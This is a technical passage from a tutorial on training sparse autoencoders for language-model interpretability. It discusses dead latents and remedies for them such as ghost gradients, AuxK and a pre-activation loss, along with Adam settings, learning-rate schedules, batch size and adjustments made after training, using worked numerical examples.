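If a token's reconstruction error is (1, 0) and the only dead latent has a decoder column of (0.8, 0.6) and a pre-activation of −3, the latent's output is (0.04, 0.03). Scaling this to half the error's length gives (0.4, 0.3), which leaves an error of (0.6, −0.3). The squared length of the error falls from 1 to 0.45, so step 5 multiplies by about 2.2. The remaining error has a positive dot product with the decoder column (0.30), so a larger output would reduce the loss, and the gradient raises the pre-activation.

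Training treats both scaling factors as constants when computing gradients. Otherwise, step 3 would cancel any change in the size of this latent's pre-activation, so the pre-activation would have no effect.

Anthropic chose half the error's length because the gradient tends to increase an output that is too short. With a single dead latent, however, the gradient raises the pre-activation only if the cosine similarity between the latent's column and the error is above 0.5. For a column of (0, 1), the scaled output in the example would be (0, 0.5), which only adds error. The gradient would lower the pre-activation on that token, but it would also turn the column towards the error. Over many tokens, the latent learns both a direction and a set of inputs on which that direction helps.

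Anthropic reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, often none, and performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. The method roughly doubles the compute for training the SAE, but it saves compute overall if more than half of the latents would otherwise die. For example, if 60% of a million latents would die, an SAE with 400,000 latents and ghost gradients has as many live ones for about 80% of the compute.

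### A bug that helped, and a change of view

A month later, Anthropic disclosed that a bug had marked all latents as dead for the first part of training, so the ghost loss applied to the whole dictionary. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also reported that ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in its first experiments on larger ones. It said it did not understand well when or why they helped.

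A 2024 progress update from Google DeepMind, by Conmy, Nanda and colleagues, offers a likely explanation for the bug. In the part on ghost gradients, Senthooran Rajamanoharan differentiated the loss and noticed that the update to each dead latent shrinks as the number of dead latents grows, although reviving one latent should not depend on how many others are dead. This happens because step 3 fixes the length of the combined output. A lone dead latent has to supply all of that length, so its update can be orders of magnitude larger than when a sizeable share of the dictionary is dead.

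Rajamanoharan's fix multiplies the ghost loss by the fraction of latents that are dead, for example by 0.1 if 10% are. This consistently improved the trade-off between loss recovered and L0. The bug probably had a similar effect, since treating every latent as dead spreads the ghost loss over the whole dictionary and weakens the push on each latent. The experiments support this explanation, since results with the original loss kept improving as the period in which all latents counted as dead grew from zero to 100,000 steps (about 410 million tokens), while the length of this period hardly mattered with the corrected loss.

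The models in the same experiments ranged from a one-layer model to Pythia-2.8B, with SAEs trained on MLP activations, MLP outputs and the residual stream. The original ghost gradients beat training with no remedy for dead latents but typically did worse than resampling. The corrected version was competitive with resampling. Resampling did relatively better on MLP activations, while ghost gradients did relatively better on MLP outputs. Dropping step 5 made little difference. The DeepMind team saw no compelling reason to switch and kept resampling as its default.

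In March 2024, Anthropic reported that several of its earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements, because bug fixes and other changes had lowered its training losses. Its earlier notes on ghost gradients now open with a warning that its views have changed and a pointer to that update. A method for reviving dead latents can therefore look valuable mainly because something else in the training setup is killing them.

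### AuxK

Gao and colleagues modelled AuxK on ghost gradients but made it simpler and cheaper. It adds a second reconstruction task for the dead latents:

```
e      =  x − x̂                     error left by the live latents
ê      =  W_dec z_aux               z_aux keeps the k_aux largest dead latents
L_aux  =  ‖e − ê‖²
total  =  ‖x − x̂‖²  +  α L_aux      α = 1/32
```

Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two near d/2, such as 512 for GPT-2 small, and found that results were not very sensitive to k_aux or α. They normalized the auxiliary error separately for each token because the size of e changes during training.

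In the toy SAE from the first section with k = 1, the token (4, 3) activates only the first latent, with value 2.8. The reconstruction is (3.8, 1), which leaves an error of (0.2, 2). Suppose the second latent, whose column is (0, 1), counts as dead because it never has the largest pre-activation. Its pre-activation here is 1.8, so ê = (0, 1.8) and L_aux is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. The main loss gives this latent no gradient, but the auxiliary loss pushes its value up towards 2, the second coordinate of the error. This makes the latent more likely to be selected on tokens where the first latent is weaker.

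Unlike ghost gradients, AuxK needs neither the exponential nor the rescaling to half length. But AuxK gives no gradient to a latent whose pre-activation is negative on every token, as happens when the activations have a large mean, whereas ghost gradients can at least in principle.

The two methods also require different amounts of compute. Most of an SAE's compute goes into multiplying the activation by every encoder row. AuxK reuses the pre-activations from the main pass and only decodes a few hundred more latents, so it increases compute by about 10%. That increase is worthwhile if AuxK keeps more than about 9% of the dictionary from dying.

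Each dead latent gets little auxiliary signal when many latents are dead. If 90% of 2 million latents are dead, 512 slots per token and a batch of 131,072 tokens give each dead latent about 37 tokens per step on average. As the number of dead latents falls, each gets a larger share of the slots. Once fewer than k_aux latents are dead, each one takes part on every token where its pre-activation is positive.

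A latent counts as dead after 10 million tokens without firing, which takes only 76 steps with batches this large, so AuxK also acts on latents that are merely rare. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million would count as dead about 37% of the time. The auxiliary loss then trains it on the remaining reconstruction error, even if that error is unrelated to the latent's own feature. Gao and colleagues describe one in 10 million as roughly the lowest rate at which a latent can fire under this rule.

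### A loss on silent latents

Anthropic's 2025 recipe for JumpReLU SAEs has a more direct method, which it calls the pre-act loss. For each latent whose pre-activation z_i is below its threshold θ_i, the loss grows in proportion to the gap:

```
L_P  =  λ_P Σ_i ReLU(θ_i − z_i) ‖v_i‖        λ_P = 3 × 10⁻⁶
```

Anthropic writes this formula with the latent's value f_i in place of z_i. Taken literally, that version gives a silent latent's encoder no gradient, because f_i stays at zero when the encoder weights change slightly. The term would only lower the threshold and shorten the decoder column. Its name and purpose suggest that Anthropic meant the pre-activation z_i.

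The coefficient has to be tiny because the term acts on every token where a latent is inactive, while the other parts of the loss train the latent only on tokens where it fires or nearly fires. Anthropic's rule is to make it smaller than the other coefficients by a factor of the typical firing rate.

Suppose the ordinary gradient on a latent's value is about 1 on each token where it fires. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on one token in about 1,300, so its ordinary gradient averages 8 × 10⁻⁴ per token. A λ_P of 1 would push it upwards over 1,000 times as hard, and every latent would drift towards firing all the time. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the push is about 250 times weaker than the ordinary gradient, so it has little effect on a useful latent. The push and the ordinary gradient are equal only for a latent that fires on about one token in 330,000.

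A coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is lower than the firing-rate rule alone would require at this dictionary size. It suits very wide SAEs better, because with 10 million latents and the same L0, the average firing rate is 10⁻⁵.

Even a tiny gradient can revive a dead latent, because Adam turns it into a full-sized step if it is steady. A completely dead latent has no other gradient, so at Anthropic's default learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ its bias rises by about 1 in 5,000 steps.

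The pre-act loss turns every dead latent's encoder row towards the mean of the data, because its gradient for that row is −λ_P ‖v_i‖ times the average activation. The reconstruction error affects what a latent learns only after the latent starts firing. Anthropic calls the pre-act loss extremely helpful for reducing dead latents but gives no numbers.

A penalty on the weights can also reduce death without targeting dead latents. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, train SAEs in which each top-level latent has its own small SAE for more specific concepts. Instead of AuxK, they penalize the overlap between each top-level latent's encoder row and every other latent's decoder column:

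```
L_ortho  =  ‖W_enc W_dec − diag(W_enc W_dec)‖_F / (m² − m)
```

Here m counts only the top-level latents, diag keeps the diagonal of the matrix, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The penalty does not apply to a latent's match with its own column.

Muchane and colleagues introduced this penalty to discourage redundant latents, such as several for "dog". They found that it was also excellent at preventing dead latents, though they don't consider it crucial to their design. They don't explain why it has this effect. One possibility is that when two latents in a TopK SAE have similar directions, the stronger one keeps the weaker one out of the top K, and the penalty pushes them apart. Computing the penalty requires multiplying every encoder row by every decoder column, so the compute grows with the square of the number of latents. This is practical for a small top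 level but takes a lot of compute for a dictionary of millions.

### Preventing death or reviving the dead

The table compares the four methods aimed at dead latents.

| Method | Can reach a latent whose pre-activation is always negative | Points it at the reconstruction error | Extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Yes | Yes, if drawn by loss | Small, a few times per run |
| Ghost gradients | Yes | Yes | About 100% |
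| AuxK | No | Yes | About 10% |
| Pre-act loss | Yes | No | Very little |

In an ablation on GPT-2 small with 2 million latents and k = 32, Gao and colleagues saw 90% of latents die without remedies. They credit most of the improvement to AuxK and transpose initialization together. With either or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell for the rest of training.

Transpose initialization prevents latents from dying, and AuxK revives those that die anyway. Either alone reversed the trend in this ablation, so a run that already uses transpose initialization may gain less from AuxK than the 90% figure suggests. Other models may also behave differently, since GPT-2's activations have low outlier severity.

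The 7% of latents that were dead in Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents may also be more than their method would leave after longer training. They lacked the resources to train that SAE to convergence, and in the ablation the number of dead latents was still falling as training went on.

Prevention alone has kept dead latents rare in some runs, including those with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe (under 1% dead) and with aligned training. Gao and colleagues' ReLU baselines also generally had few dead latents, about as many as the TopK SAEs or fewer. They relied on a ramp over the first 5% of training for GPT-4, but resampled dead latents four times for GPT-2 small.

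Anthropic's earlier measures have not prevented dead latents in every SAE. Gao and colleagues cite another Anthropic SAE from 2024 with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive. Anthropic then added the pre-act loss to its 2025 recipe, which suggests its earlier measures were not enough once it moved to JumpReLU and larger dictionaries. A low death rate with a few million latents is therefore weak evidence that a run with ten times as many will also have a low death rate.

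### Useful latents or merely live ones

A latent counts as alive if it fires just once in the counting window, which is a weak test of usefulness. The latents in Nanda's cluster passed it but added almost nothing to the loss recovered.

Gao and colleagues' scaling law gives a rough estimate of how much reviving dead latents would reduce reconstruction error if the revived latents were as good as the others. The law, fitted to SAEs on GPT-4, predicts normalized MSE from dictionary size and k. At k = 32, it gives an error of about 0.40 for 200,000 latents and 0.34 for 2 million. If 90% of a dictionary with 2 million latents is dead, reviving those latents should therefore lower the error by about 16%. If a method revives that many latents and the error falls by much less, the revived latents are probably contributing little to reconstruction. The estimate applies only loosely to other models.

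Keeping latents alive does not always ensure good reconstruction. In the DeepMind experiments, the original ghost gradients kept latents alive, but the SAEs typically recovered less of the language model's loss than SAEs trained with resampling at the same L0. Wang and colleagues' comparison with AuxK on attention outputs showed a similar mismatch.

Other evidence is more favourable. Anthropic compared ghost gradients with resampling at equal numbers of live latents, so the latents that ghost gradients kept alive were about as useful for reconstruction as the others. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with AuxK and found no second peak of very rare latents in the firing rates over 15 million tokens, so AuxK did not simply move dead latents into a cluster like Nanda's. Neither result shows that the revived latents are interpretable.

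A more direct test would mark the latents that a method revives, delete them after training and measure how much the error rises, as Nanda did for the rare cluster. The test would need a control group of latents that never died and fire at similar rates, because deleting a rarely firing latent raises the average error less, even when it represents a real feature.

The live latents in an SAE can still be useful when most of the others are dead. Conmy and Nanda trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on GPT-2 XL, and most of them were dead, but one of the live latents responded to anger. Adding its decoder column to the model's activations produced angry text more effectively, for the same damage to the model's predictions, than a published steering vector built from the difference between the model's activations on "Anger" and "Calm".

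## Optimizer, learning rate and batch size

SAEs are usually trained with Adam. Its settings need some care because in a typical batch many latents don't fire on any token, so they get no gradient from the main loss.

### How Adam sets the size of a step

For each weight w with gradient g, Adam keeps two running averages and moves the weight according to their ratio:

```
a ← β₁ a + (1 − β₁) g          running average of the gradient
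s ← β₂ s + (1 − β₂) g²         running average of its square
w ← w − η × a / (√s + ε)       update
```

η is the learning rate. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget old gradients. Their usual values are 0.9 and 0.999, which correspond to memories of roughly 10 and 1,000 steps. ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so Adam also scales them up early in the run to compensate.

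If a weight gets the same gradient on every batch, a/√s equals 1 and the weight moves by η per step, whether the gradient is 0.001 or 10. If the gradient keeps changing sign, a stays near zero and the weight moves much less.

### A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens

With batches of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires on about one in 100,000 tokens fires 0.04 times per batch on average, so it gets a gradient from about one batch in 25. With batches of 131,072 tokens, it fires 1.3 times per batch on average and gets a gradient from 73% of batches.

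With the smaller batch, suppose each firing gives one of the latent's weights the same gradient g. The average s covers about 40 firings and settles near g²/25, so √s is about g/5. The average a mostly decays between firings. When the latent fires, a rises to about 0.1g and the weight moves by 0.5η. The weight moves by 0.45η on the next step, then by 0.41η, and so on, for a total of about 5η. Nine tenths of this movement comes after the firing step, when the latent is usually inactive.

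Adam therefore partly makes up for how rarely a latent gets a gradient. Compared with a latent that gets the same gradient in every batch, one that gets it in 4% of batches moves 4% as fast under plain gradient descent and about 20% as fast under Adam. The table extends the calculation to rarer latents.

| Latent fires once in | Batches of 4,096 with a firing | Movement per firing | Batches of 131,072 with a firing | Movement per firing |
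|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | 4% | 5η | 73% | under 1η |
| 1 million tokens | 0.4% | 15η | 12% | 3η |
| 10 million tokens | 0.04% | 30η | 1.3% | 9η |

A firing can move each coordinate by at most about 32η, because it always leaves s at 0.001g² or more. That is still a large change to base on one token. At η = 10⁻⁴ and d = 768, moving every coordinate by 30η turns a unit-length decoder column by about 5 degrees.

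### Momentum after a latent goes silent

The setting β₁ controls momentum, the tendency of a weight to keep moving in the direction of recent gradients. In SAEs, unlike in most networks, momentum can keep lowering a latent's response after the latent stops firing. Suppose a latent stops firing after many batches in a row have pushed its response down. With β₁ = 0, its weights stop moving at once. With β₁ = 0.9, the average a shrinks by only 10% per step, so each weight moves another 9η in the same direction. With β₁ = 0.99, each weight moves about 100η. The main loss gives no gradient that could stop this drift because the latent isn't firing.

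The drift can be large enough to matter. When activations are scaled to length √d with d = 768, a random latent's pre-activation has a typical size of 1. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the drift can lower the latent's response to the tokens it used to fire on by up to 0.3 when β₁ = 0.9 and by up to 3 when β₁ = 0.99.

In February 2024, Anthropic listed a change to Adam's β₁ among its improvements to SAE training. Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes a replication of this change on three sites of a two-layer model. Setting β₁ to 0 typically gave a better trade-off between loss recovered and L0 and never made results worse. The post lists the baseline β₁ as 0.99, which is more momentum than the usual 0.9, so the gain over 0.9 may be smaller.

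β₁ also interacts with other settings. When Google DeepMind stopped subtracting the decoder bias from the input, SAEs trained with β₁ = 0.99 became slightly worse, while those trained with β₁ = 0 hardly changed.

Anthropic reported in March 2024 that the choice of β₁ no longer made a difference, and its recipe from the following month uses 0.9. Gao and colleagues also use 0.9 and found no major benefit from tuning β₁ or β₂. Lieberum and colleagues kept β₁ = 0 for Gemma Scope. These results fit the drift explanation, since momentum should do the most harm in a setup that already tends to produce many dead latents. Zero looks like a safe default, but it probably doesn't help a run that already has few dead latents.

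### Why epsilon has to be so small

Adam's updates shouldn't depend on the scale of the loss, because multiplying every gradient by a constant scales a and √s equally. This holds only while ε is much smaller than √s. In an SAE, √s can be extremely small for rare latents, because the code averages gradients over the whole batch and very few tokens contribute to a rare latent's gradient.

Gao and colleagues scale activations to length one, so a single firing might plausibly give one decoder weight a gradient of 0.005. Averaged over a batch of 131,072 tokens, that becomes 4 × 10⁻⁸. For a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens, √s, the square root of Adam's running average of squared gradients, is about nine times smaller, at 4.4 × 10⁻⁹. Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸ is more than twice this value, so the latent's updates shrink to 31% of their intended size. Latents that fire often keep almost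 their full updates, so the rare ones train more slowly.

Gao and colleagues set ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ in many of their experiments, one sixteenth of the usual value. With that setting, the rare latent in this example keeps 88% of its update instead of 31%. They found that a small enough ε prevented the problem and that further tuning brought no significant benefit, though they lowered it further for some of the largest runs to be safe. Lieberum and colleagues used the usual 10⁻⁸ with batches of 4,096. Averaging over 32 times fewer tokens makes the gradients 32 times larger, so the same rare latent would keep about 80% of its update. Anyone who copies the large batch should therefore copy the small ε too.

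### Learning rate and dictionary size

Gao and colleagues swept learning rates on small TopK SAEs of different sizes and found that the largest rate at which training still converged was proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of latents. They extrapolated this trend to choose rates for larger SAEs. If the limit is 4 × 10⁻⁴ for 16,384 latents, the rule gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ for 131,072 latents and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for a million.

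The way Adam treats rare latents suggests a reason, though Gao and colleagues don't give one. With k active latents per token and N tokens per batch, the average latent fires Nk/m times per batch. If the gradients from different tokens mostly disagree, each firing moves a weight by roughly

```
η × √(m / (N k))
```

Quadrupling the dictionary size doubles this movement, so keeping it constant requires halving the learning rate. The formula also suggests that larger batches can use higher rates, but published settings don't clearly support this. Gao and colleagues swept rates from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ for their ReLU baselines at 131,072 tokens per batch, and that range includes the 7 × 10⁻⁵ that Gemma Scope used at 4,096.

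Gemma Scope used that rate for every SAE, from 16,384 latents to about a million, although the rule gives limits for these two sizes that differ by a factor of eight. This is consistent with the rule if 7 × 10⁻⁵ is low enough for the widest SAEs. The narrow ones could then have trained faster at a higher rate, but each was trained on at least 4 billion tokens, which was long enough at the lower rate. Anthropic varies the rate with dictionary size and training length, and suggested 5 × 10⁻⁵ as a default in April 2024.

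The best learning rate also depends on when training stops. Gao and colleagues found that the rate that gives the lowest loss at convergence was about four times smaller than the rate that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. A lower rate makes slower progress but lets the weights settle closer to the minimum instead of jumping around it.

Larger dictionaries also need more tokens to converge. The number of tokens grew roughly as m^0.6 on GPT-2 small and m^0.65 on GPT-4, where m is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore needed about four times as many tokens and, since each token also requires ten times as much computation, about 40 times the compute. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because tokens grow more slowly than latents and each latent would eventually get too little data to learn from.

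### Learning rate and dead latents

High learning rates can also kill latents. Simon and colleagues found that a large rate could do this even when every latent was alive at initialization. Gao and colleagues noticed informally that lowering the rate reduced the number of dead latents. In informal experiments on a one-layer model, lower rates killed fewer latents early on, but the SAEs settled at a higher L0 without recovering more of the language model's loss. Those runs stopped early, so they are weak evidence about which rate is best.

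Centering makes the learning rate easier to choose, because a decoder bias that starts at the centre of the activations doesn't need a high rate to get there. Simon and colleagues swept rates from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ and found that the share of dead latents stayed low in centred SAEs but varied widely with the rate in uncentred ones. A coarser sweep is therefore enough for a centred SAE.

### Warming up

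Many recipes start with a low learning rate and raise it over the first steps. Lieberum and colleagues started at a tenth of the final rate and raised it along a cosine curve over 1,000 steps, about 0.1% of their shortest runs.

Warmup should matter most at high learning rates and on wide language models, because Adam's first steps can be large. On the first step, a/√s is 1 or −1 for every weight with a gradient, apart from the effect of ε, so each of these weights moves by the full η even if its gradient is mostly noise. When the tokens behind a latent's gradient are similar, the changes to its encoder row add up in the row's response to those tokens. On activations of length √d, that response can change by about 0.8ηd. For d = 768, this is 0.03 at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.6 at 10⁻³. For d = 4,096, it is 3.3 at 10⁻³, which is several times the typical pre-activation.

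Most evidence in favour of learning-rate warmup comes from early experiments at high rates. On a one-layer model, with SAEs of about 65,000 and 131,000 latents and a rate of 1.2 × 10⁻³, adding warmup improved loss recovered. These runs used warmup both at the start and after each resampling of dead latents, so it's unclear which use helped. The developer of an early open set of SAEs for GPT-2 small also counted warmup among the three most useful techniques. However, Gao and colleagues generally used a constant rate and still trained SAEs with 16 million latents, so warmup isn't necessary when the rest of the training setup is good. It takes so few steps that including it is harmless.

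### Decaying the rate at the end

Anthropic's April 2024 and January 2025 recipes both lower the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20% of training. The rate averages half its normal value during the decay, which reduces how far the weights can move over the whole run by 10%, but the decay lets the weights settle instead of jumping with each noisy batch. Anthropic reports no comparison with a constant rate. Gemma Scope's training settings include a warmup but no decay.

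Gao and colleagues tried several decay schedules and found that decay didn't consistently reduce the number of tokens needed to converge, so they kept the learning rate constant. They don't describe the schedules, so we can't tell from their result whether linear decay is better than cosine decay, which falls slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end.

Their result conflicts with Anthropic's practice less than it seems to. Anthropic trains for a fixed number of steps, 200,000 by default, and wants the lowest loss at the end. Gao and colleagues measured how quickly a run converges, and the lower learning rate that is best for convergence already provides much of the benefit of decay. Two of their other observations support decay in a fixed-length run. First, their best rate for a fixed compute budget is four times their best rate for convergence, which suggests starting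 high and finishing low. Second, the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the rate of an SAE that had been training at the best rate for a fixed compute budget. They list learning rate schedules among possible improvements to their method.

### Lowering the rate after resampling

Resampling gives dead latents new weights and resets their running averages in Adam to zero. Adam scales up these averages at the start of a run, but common implementations keep one step count for the whole weight matrix, so they don't scale them up again after a reset. The average gradient, a, recovers within tens of steps, but the average squared gradient, s, takes thousands. Adam divides by √s, which is far too small for a while, so the updates are too large.

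For a weight with a steady gradient and Adam's usual β values, the first update after a reset is about 3.2η. The updates grow to 6.6η by the twelfth step and are still 1.3η at the thousandth. With β₁ = 0, the first update is 32η. A new latent can therefore move away from the direction it was given at resampling before it has learned anything useful.

In the informal experiments on the one-layer model, the learning rate was cut to a tenth after each resampling and raised again along a cosine curve over 1,000 steps. For β₁ = 0.9, this almost exactly offsets the error, keeping the updates between about 0.3η and 1.3η. The cut helped less than choosing good new directions, since replacing the resampling method with ordinary random reinitialization greatly reduced the loss recovered. The cut also slows all the live latents for 1,000 steps, which is a small drawback if resampling happens only a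 few times per run.

### Gradient clipping

If the combined length of all the gradients in a step exceeds a cap, gradient clipping multiplies every gradient by the same factor to bring the combined length down to the cap. Anthropic sets the cap at 1.

Gradient clipping helps on the occasional extreme batch. Clipping every step by the same factor would change nothing, because Adam already cancels the overall scale of the gradients. Suppose every gradient in one batch is 40 times its usual size g. Without clipping, s jumps from g² to 2.6g², and the batch moves each weight by about 25η in total. √s then stays too large for several hundred steps, so ordinary updates start out about 40% too small. If the gradient norm is usually 0.5 and the cap is 1, clipping reduces the extreme gradients to twice their usual size, and the batch moves each weight by only about 2η in total.

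Gao and colleagues clipped gradients when training autoencoders on GPT-4 but not on GPT-2 small. Clipping substantially changed the loss at a fixed compute budget but had little effect on the loss at convergence. This makes sense if clipping mainly makes higher learning rates usable, because runs to convergence use lower ones.

A gradient-norm cap can't be copied between recipes that scale activations differently, because multiplying the activations by c multiplies the gradients of the reconstruction loss by c². At d = 4,096, activations of length one give gradients 4,096 times smaller than activations of length √d, so a cap of 1 that works well with Anthropic's scaling might never take effect on unit-length activations.

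### Averaging the weights

Another way to reduce the noise in the final weights is to keep a second copy that follows them slowly:

```
w_avg ← 0.999 w_avg + 0.001 w
```

An exponential moving average of the weights with a coefficient of 0.999 covers roughly the last 1,000 steps. It doesn't affect training, and it replaces the trained weights at the end. Gao and colleagues used it in all their experiments because it took little extra compute. It let them use slightly higher learning rates, and changing the coefficient brought no substantial benefit.

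Early in a run, the averaged weights are usually worse than the current weights, even with a correction for the average's starting value, because the average still includes weights from before the SAE had learned much. For runs with a fixed compute budget, Gao and colleagues therefore measured the validation loss of both and reported the lower one. Averaging and learning rate decay both reduce fluctuations at the end of training, so a run that uses one probably gains less from adding the other, though Gao and colleagues don't report testing them together.

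### Batch size

Most early SAE recipes used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used 131,072. Batch size hardly affects the loss at convergence, but they found that it matters substantially when the compute budget is fixed.

A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates for the same number of tokens. Anthropic's default run of 200,000 steps at 4,096 tokens uses 819 million tokens. With batches of 131,072, the same tokens allow only 6,250 steps. Anthropic believes 2,048 and 4,096 are below the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch no longer reduces the number of steps needed by much. Below that size, a larger batch requires few extra tokens.

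Centering matters more with so few steps. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 6,250 steps can move each coordinate of the decoder bias by only about 0.6, but when activations are scaled to length √d with d = 768, a single dominant coordinate can have a mean above 20.

The main argument for large batches is that they speed up training on many chips. Gao and colleagues split their SAE with 16 million latents into 512 parts to train it, and large batches reduced the share of time the chips spent communicating.

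According to Lieberum and colleagues, the best way to split training across chips depends on dictionary size. For a small SAE, moving activations onto the chips takes longer than the update itself, so it is better to split the batch across chips. For a wide SAE, summing the full gradients from all the chips becomes slow, so it is better to split the weights. With the weights split this way, larger batches let each chip do more arithmetic for every transfer from its slower memory. With 131,072 latents, one batch of 4,096 tokens took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, the 8 billion tokens used for an SAE of this size take about a day.

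Batch size hardly changes the computation needed per token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues reduce this computation in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) by splitting the dictionary into several smaller "expert" SAEs and sending each activation to only one of them. On GPT-2 small, these SAEs often matched the error of an ordinary TopK SAE with about a tenth of the compute.

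The saving in compute does not make rare latents easier to train. An SAE with eight experts of 24,576 latents each needs about the same compute per token as a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents in total, but it has 196,608 latents. At k = 32 and the batch size of 8,192 that Mudide and colleagues used, its average latent fires 1.3 times per batch, compared with 10.7 times for the TopK SAE. As compute per token falls and dictionaries grow, Adam's updates are based on fewer firings per latent unless the batch grows as well.

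### Alternatives to Adam

SparseAdam addresses the problem of silent latents most directly, by skipping latents that have no gradient. A latent stops moving as soon as it goes silent, even with β₁ = 0.9. For the latent that fires in one batch in 25, s no longer fades between firings, so it settles near g² instead of g²/25, and each firing moves a weight by about η instead of 5η. This may be why Wang and colleagues needed SparseAdam for their dictionary of a million latents.

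Sign-based optimizers, in their simplest form, move each weight by the learning rate η in the direction that lowers the loss, whatever the size of the gradient. A latent's weights stay still while it is silent, because their gradient is zero, and move by η when it fires, however rare that is. But a weight with a tiny, noisy gradient moves as far as one with a large, consistent gradient, so these methods depend more on large batches or a decaying learning rate.

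Muon updates a whole weight matrix at once, adjusting the running average of the gradient matrix so that the update is equally strong in every direction the gradients cover. This prevents a few dominant directions from taking up most of each step. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that Muon significantly outperformed Adam, sometimes converging up to five times faster. The experiments used a constant learning rate and 1,024-dimensional activations from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Each autoencoder trained in about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

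The speed-up may not carry over to ordinary SAEs. Bilinear autoencoders compute their latents from products of activation coordinates instead of weighted sums, so their gradients behave differently. Muon also equalizes directions across the matrix without rescaling each latent separately as Adam does, so a latent with small average gradients tends to get small updates. If two latents share the same direction and one fires a hundredth as often, Muon would move the rarer one about a hundredth as far as the other, while Adam would move it about a tenth as far. Muon might therefore converge quickly on the common latents, which account for most of the reconstruction error, and leave the rare ones undertrained. To detect this, a comparison on SAEs would have to report dead latents and firing rates as well as the loss.

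## Adjustments after training

A trained SAE usually needs a few changes before use. Some rewrite its weights in a more convenient form without changing its output, while others involve a little more training, which changes the output.

### Rescaling each latent

Anthropic's April 2024 recipe lets decoder columns take any length, because its penalty accounts for the length. As a result, a latent's value alone doesn't show how much it adds to the reconstruction.

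Anthropic therefore converts the trained SAE into an equivalent one whose columns all have length one. For a latent with encoder row e_i, encoder bias b_i and decoder column v_i, the conversion is

```
e_i′    =  ‖v_i‖ e_i
b_i′    =  ‖v_i‖ b_i
v_i′    =  v_i / ‖v_i‖
b_dec′  =  b_dec
```

Suppose a latent has encoder row (2, 1), encoder bias −1 and decoder column (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. On the activation (3, 2), its pre-activation is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, and it adds 7 × (0.3, 0.4) = (2.1, 2.8) to the reconstruction. The conversion multiplies the row and bias by 0.5 and divides the column by 0.5, so the row becomes (1, 0.5), the bias −0.5 and the column (0.6, 0.8). The pre-activation is then 3 + 1 − 0.5 = 3.5, and the latent still adds 3.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.1, 2.8). Its value now equals the length of the vector it adds.

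This works for ReLU because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. A JumpReLU latent also needs its threshold multiplied by ‖v_i‖.

Rescaling the decoder columns of a TopK SAE to unit length after training can change its output by changing the ranking of the latents. Keeping the columns at unit length throughout training avoids this.

### Folding in the decoder bias

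Lieberum and colleagues subtract the decoder bias from every input while training the Gemma Scope SAEs. Afterwards they fold this subtraction into the encoder bias, so that users can pass activations straight to the encoder. The two forms are equal because

```
W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc  =  W_enc x + (b_enc − W_enc b_dec)
```

and the bracket on the right becomes the new encoder bias. The third latent of the toy SAE has encoder row (−0.6, −0.8) and encoder bias −0.2, and the decoder bias is (1, 1). Its new encoder bias is −0.2 + 1.4 = 1.2. On the activation (0, 0.5), the pre-activation is −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, the same as before. The decoder bias still has to be added to the reconstruction at the end.

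Code that loads a folded SAE must not subtract the decoder bias again. SAELens, the library from Decode Research, has a setting that controls this subtraction. If it were wrongly switched on, the toy latent's pre-activation would be 2.2 instead of 0.8. Comparing reconstructions of the same activations before and after the conversion quickly reveals this mistake.

Lieberum and colleagues also undo the input scaling at this point by dividing the new encoder bias, the decoder bias and the thresholds by the scaling constant.

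Running a trained SAE at lower numerical precision saves memory but changes its output slightly. Lieberum and colleagues trained in 32-bit precision and then ran both the SAEs and the language model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. This had a negligible effect on the language model's loss at a given L0. The weights of an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B shrink from about 19 GB to 10 GB.

### A fixed threshold for BatchTopK

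BatchTopK compares pre-activations across a whole batch, so the latents that fire on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. With one token at a time, BatchTopK becomes TopK, and every token gets exactly k latents. In the toy example from the first section, BatchTopK with k = 1 gave the token (4, 3) two latents and a squared error of 0.08, because the other token in the batch got none. When (4, 3) is processed alone, it gets one latent and its error rises to 4.04.

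Bussmann and colleagues replace the comparison with a single threshold:

```
θ  =  average over batches of ( smallest latent value above zero in the batch )
```

The formula uses only the values left after BatchTopK's selection. If the smallest surviving values in three batches are 1.8, 1.5 and 1.2, θ is their average, 1.5. The toy SAE then keeps 2.8 and 1.8 on (4, 3) and nothing on (1.4, 1.1), regardless of the other tokens in the batch. The SAE can still use few latents on simple tokens. In Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs, the tokens with the fewest active latents were mostly start-of-text markers, whose activations carry little information.

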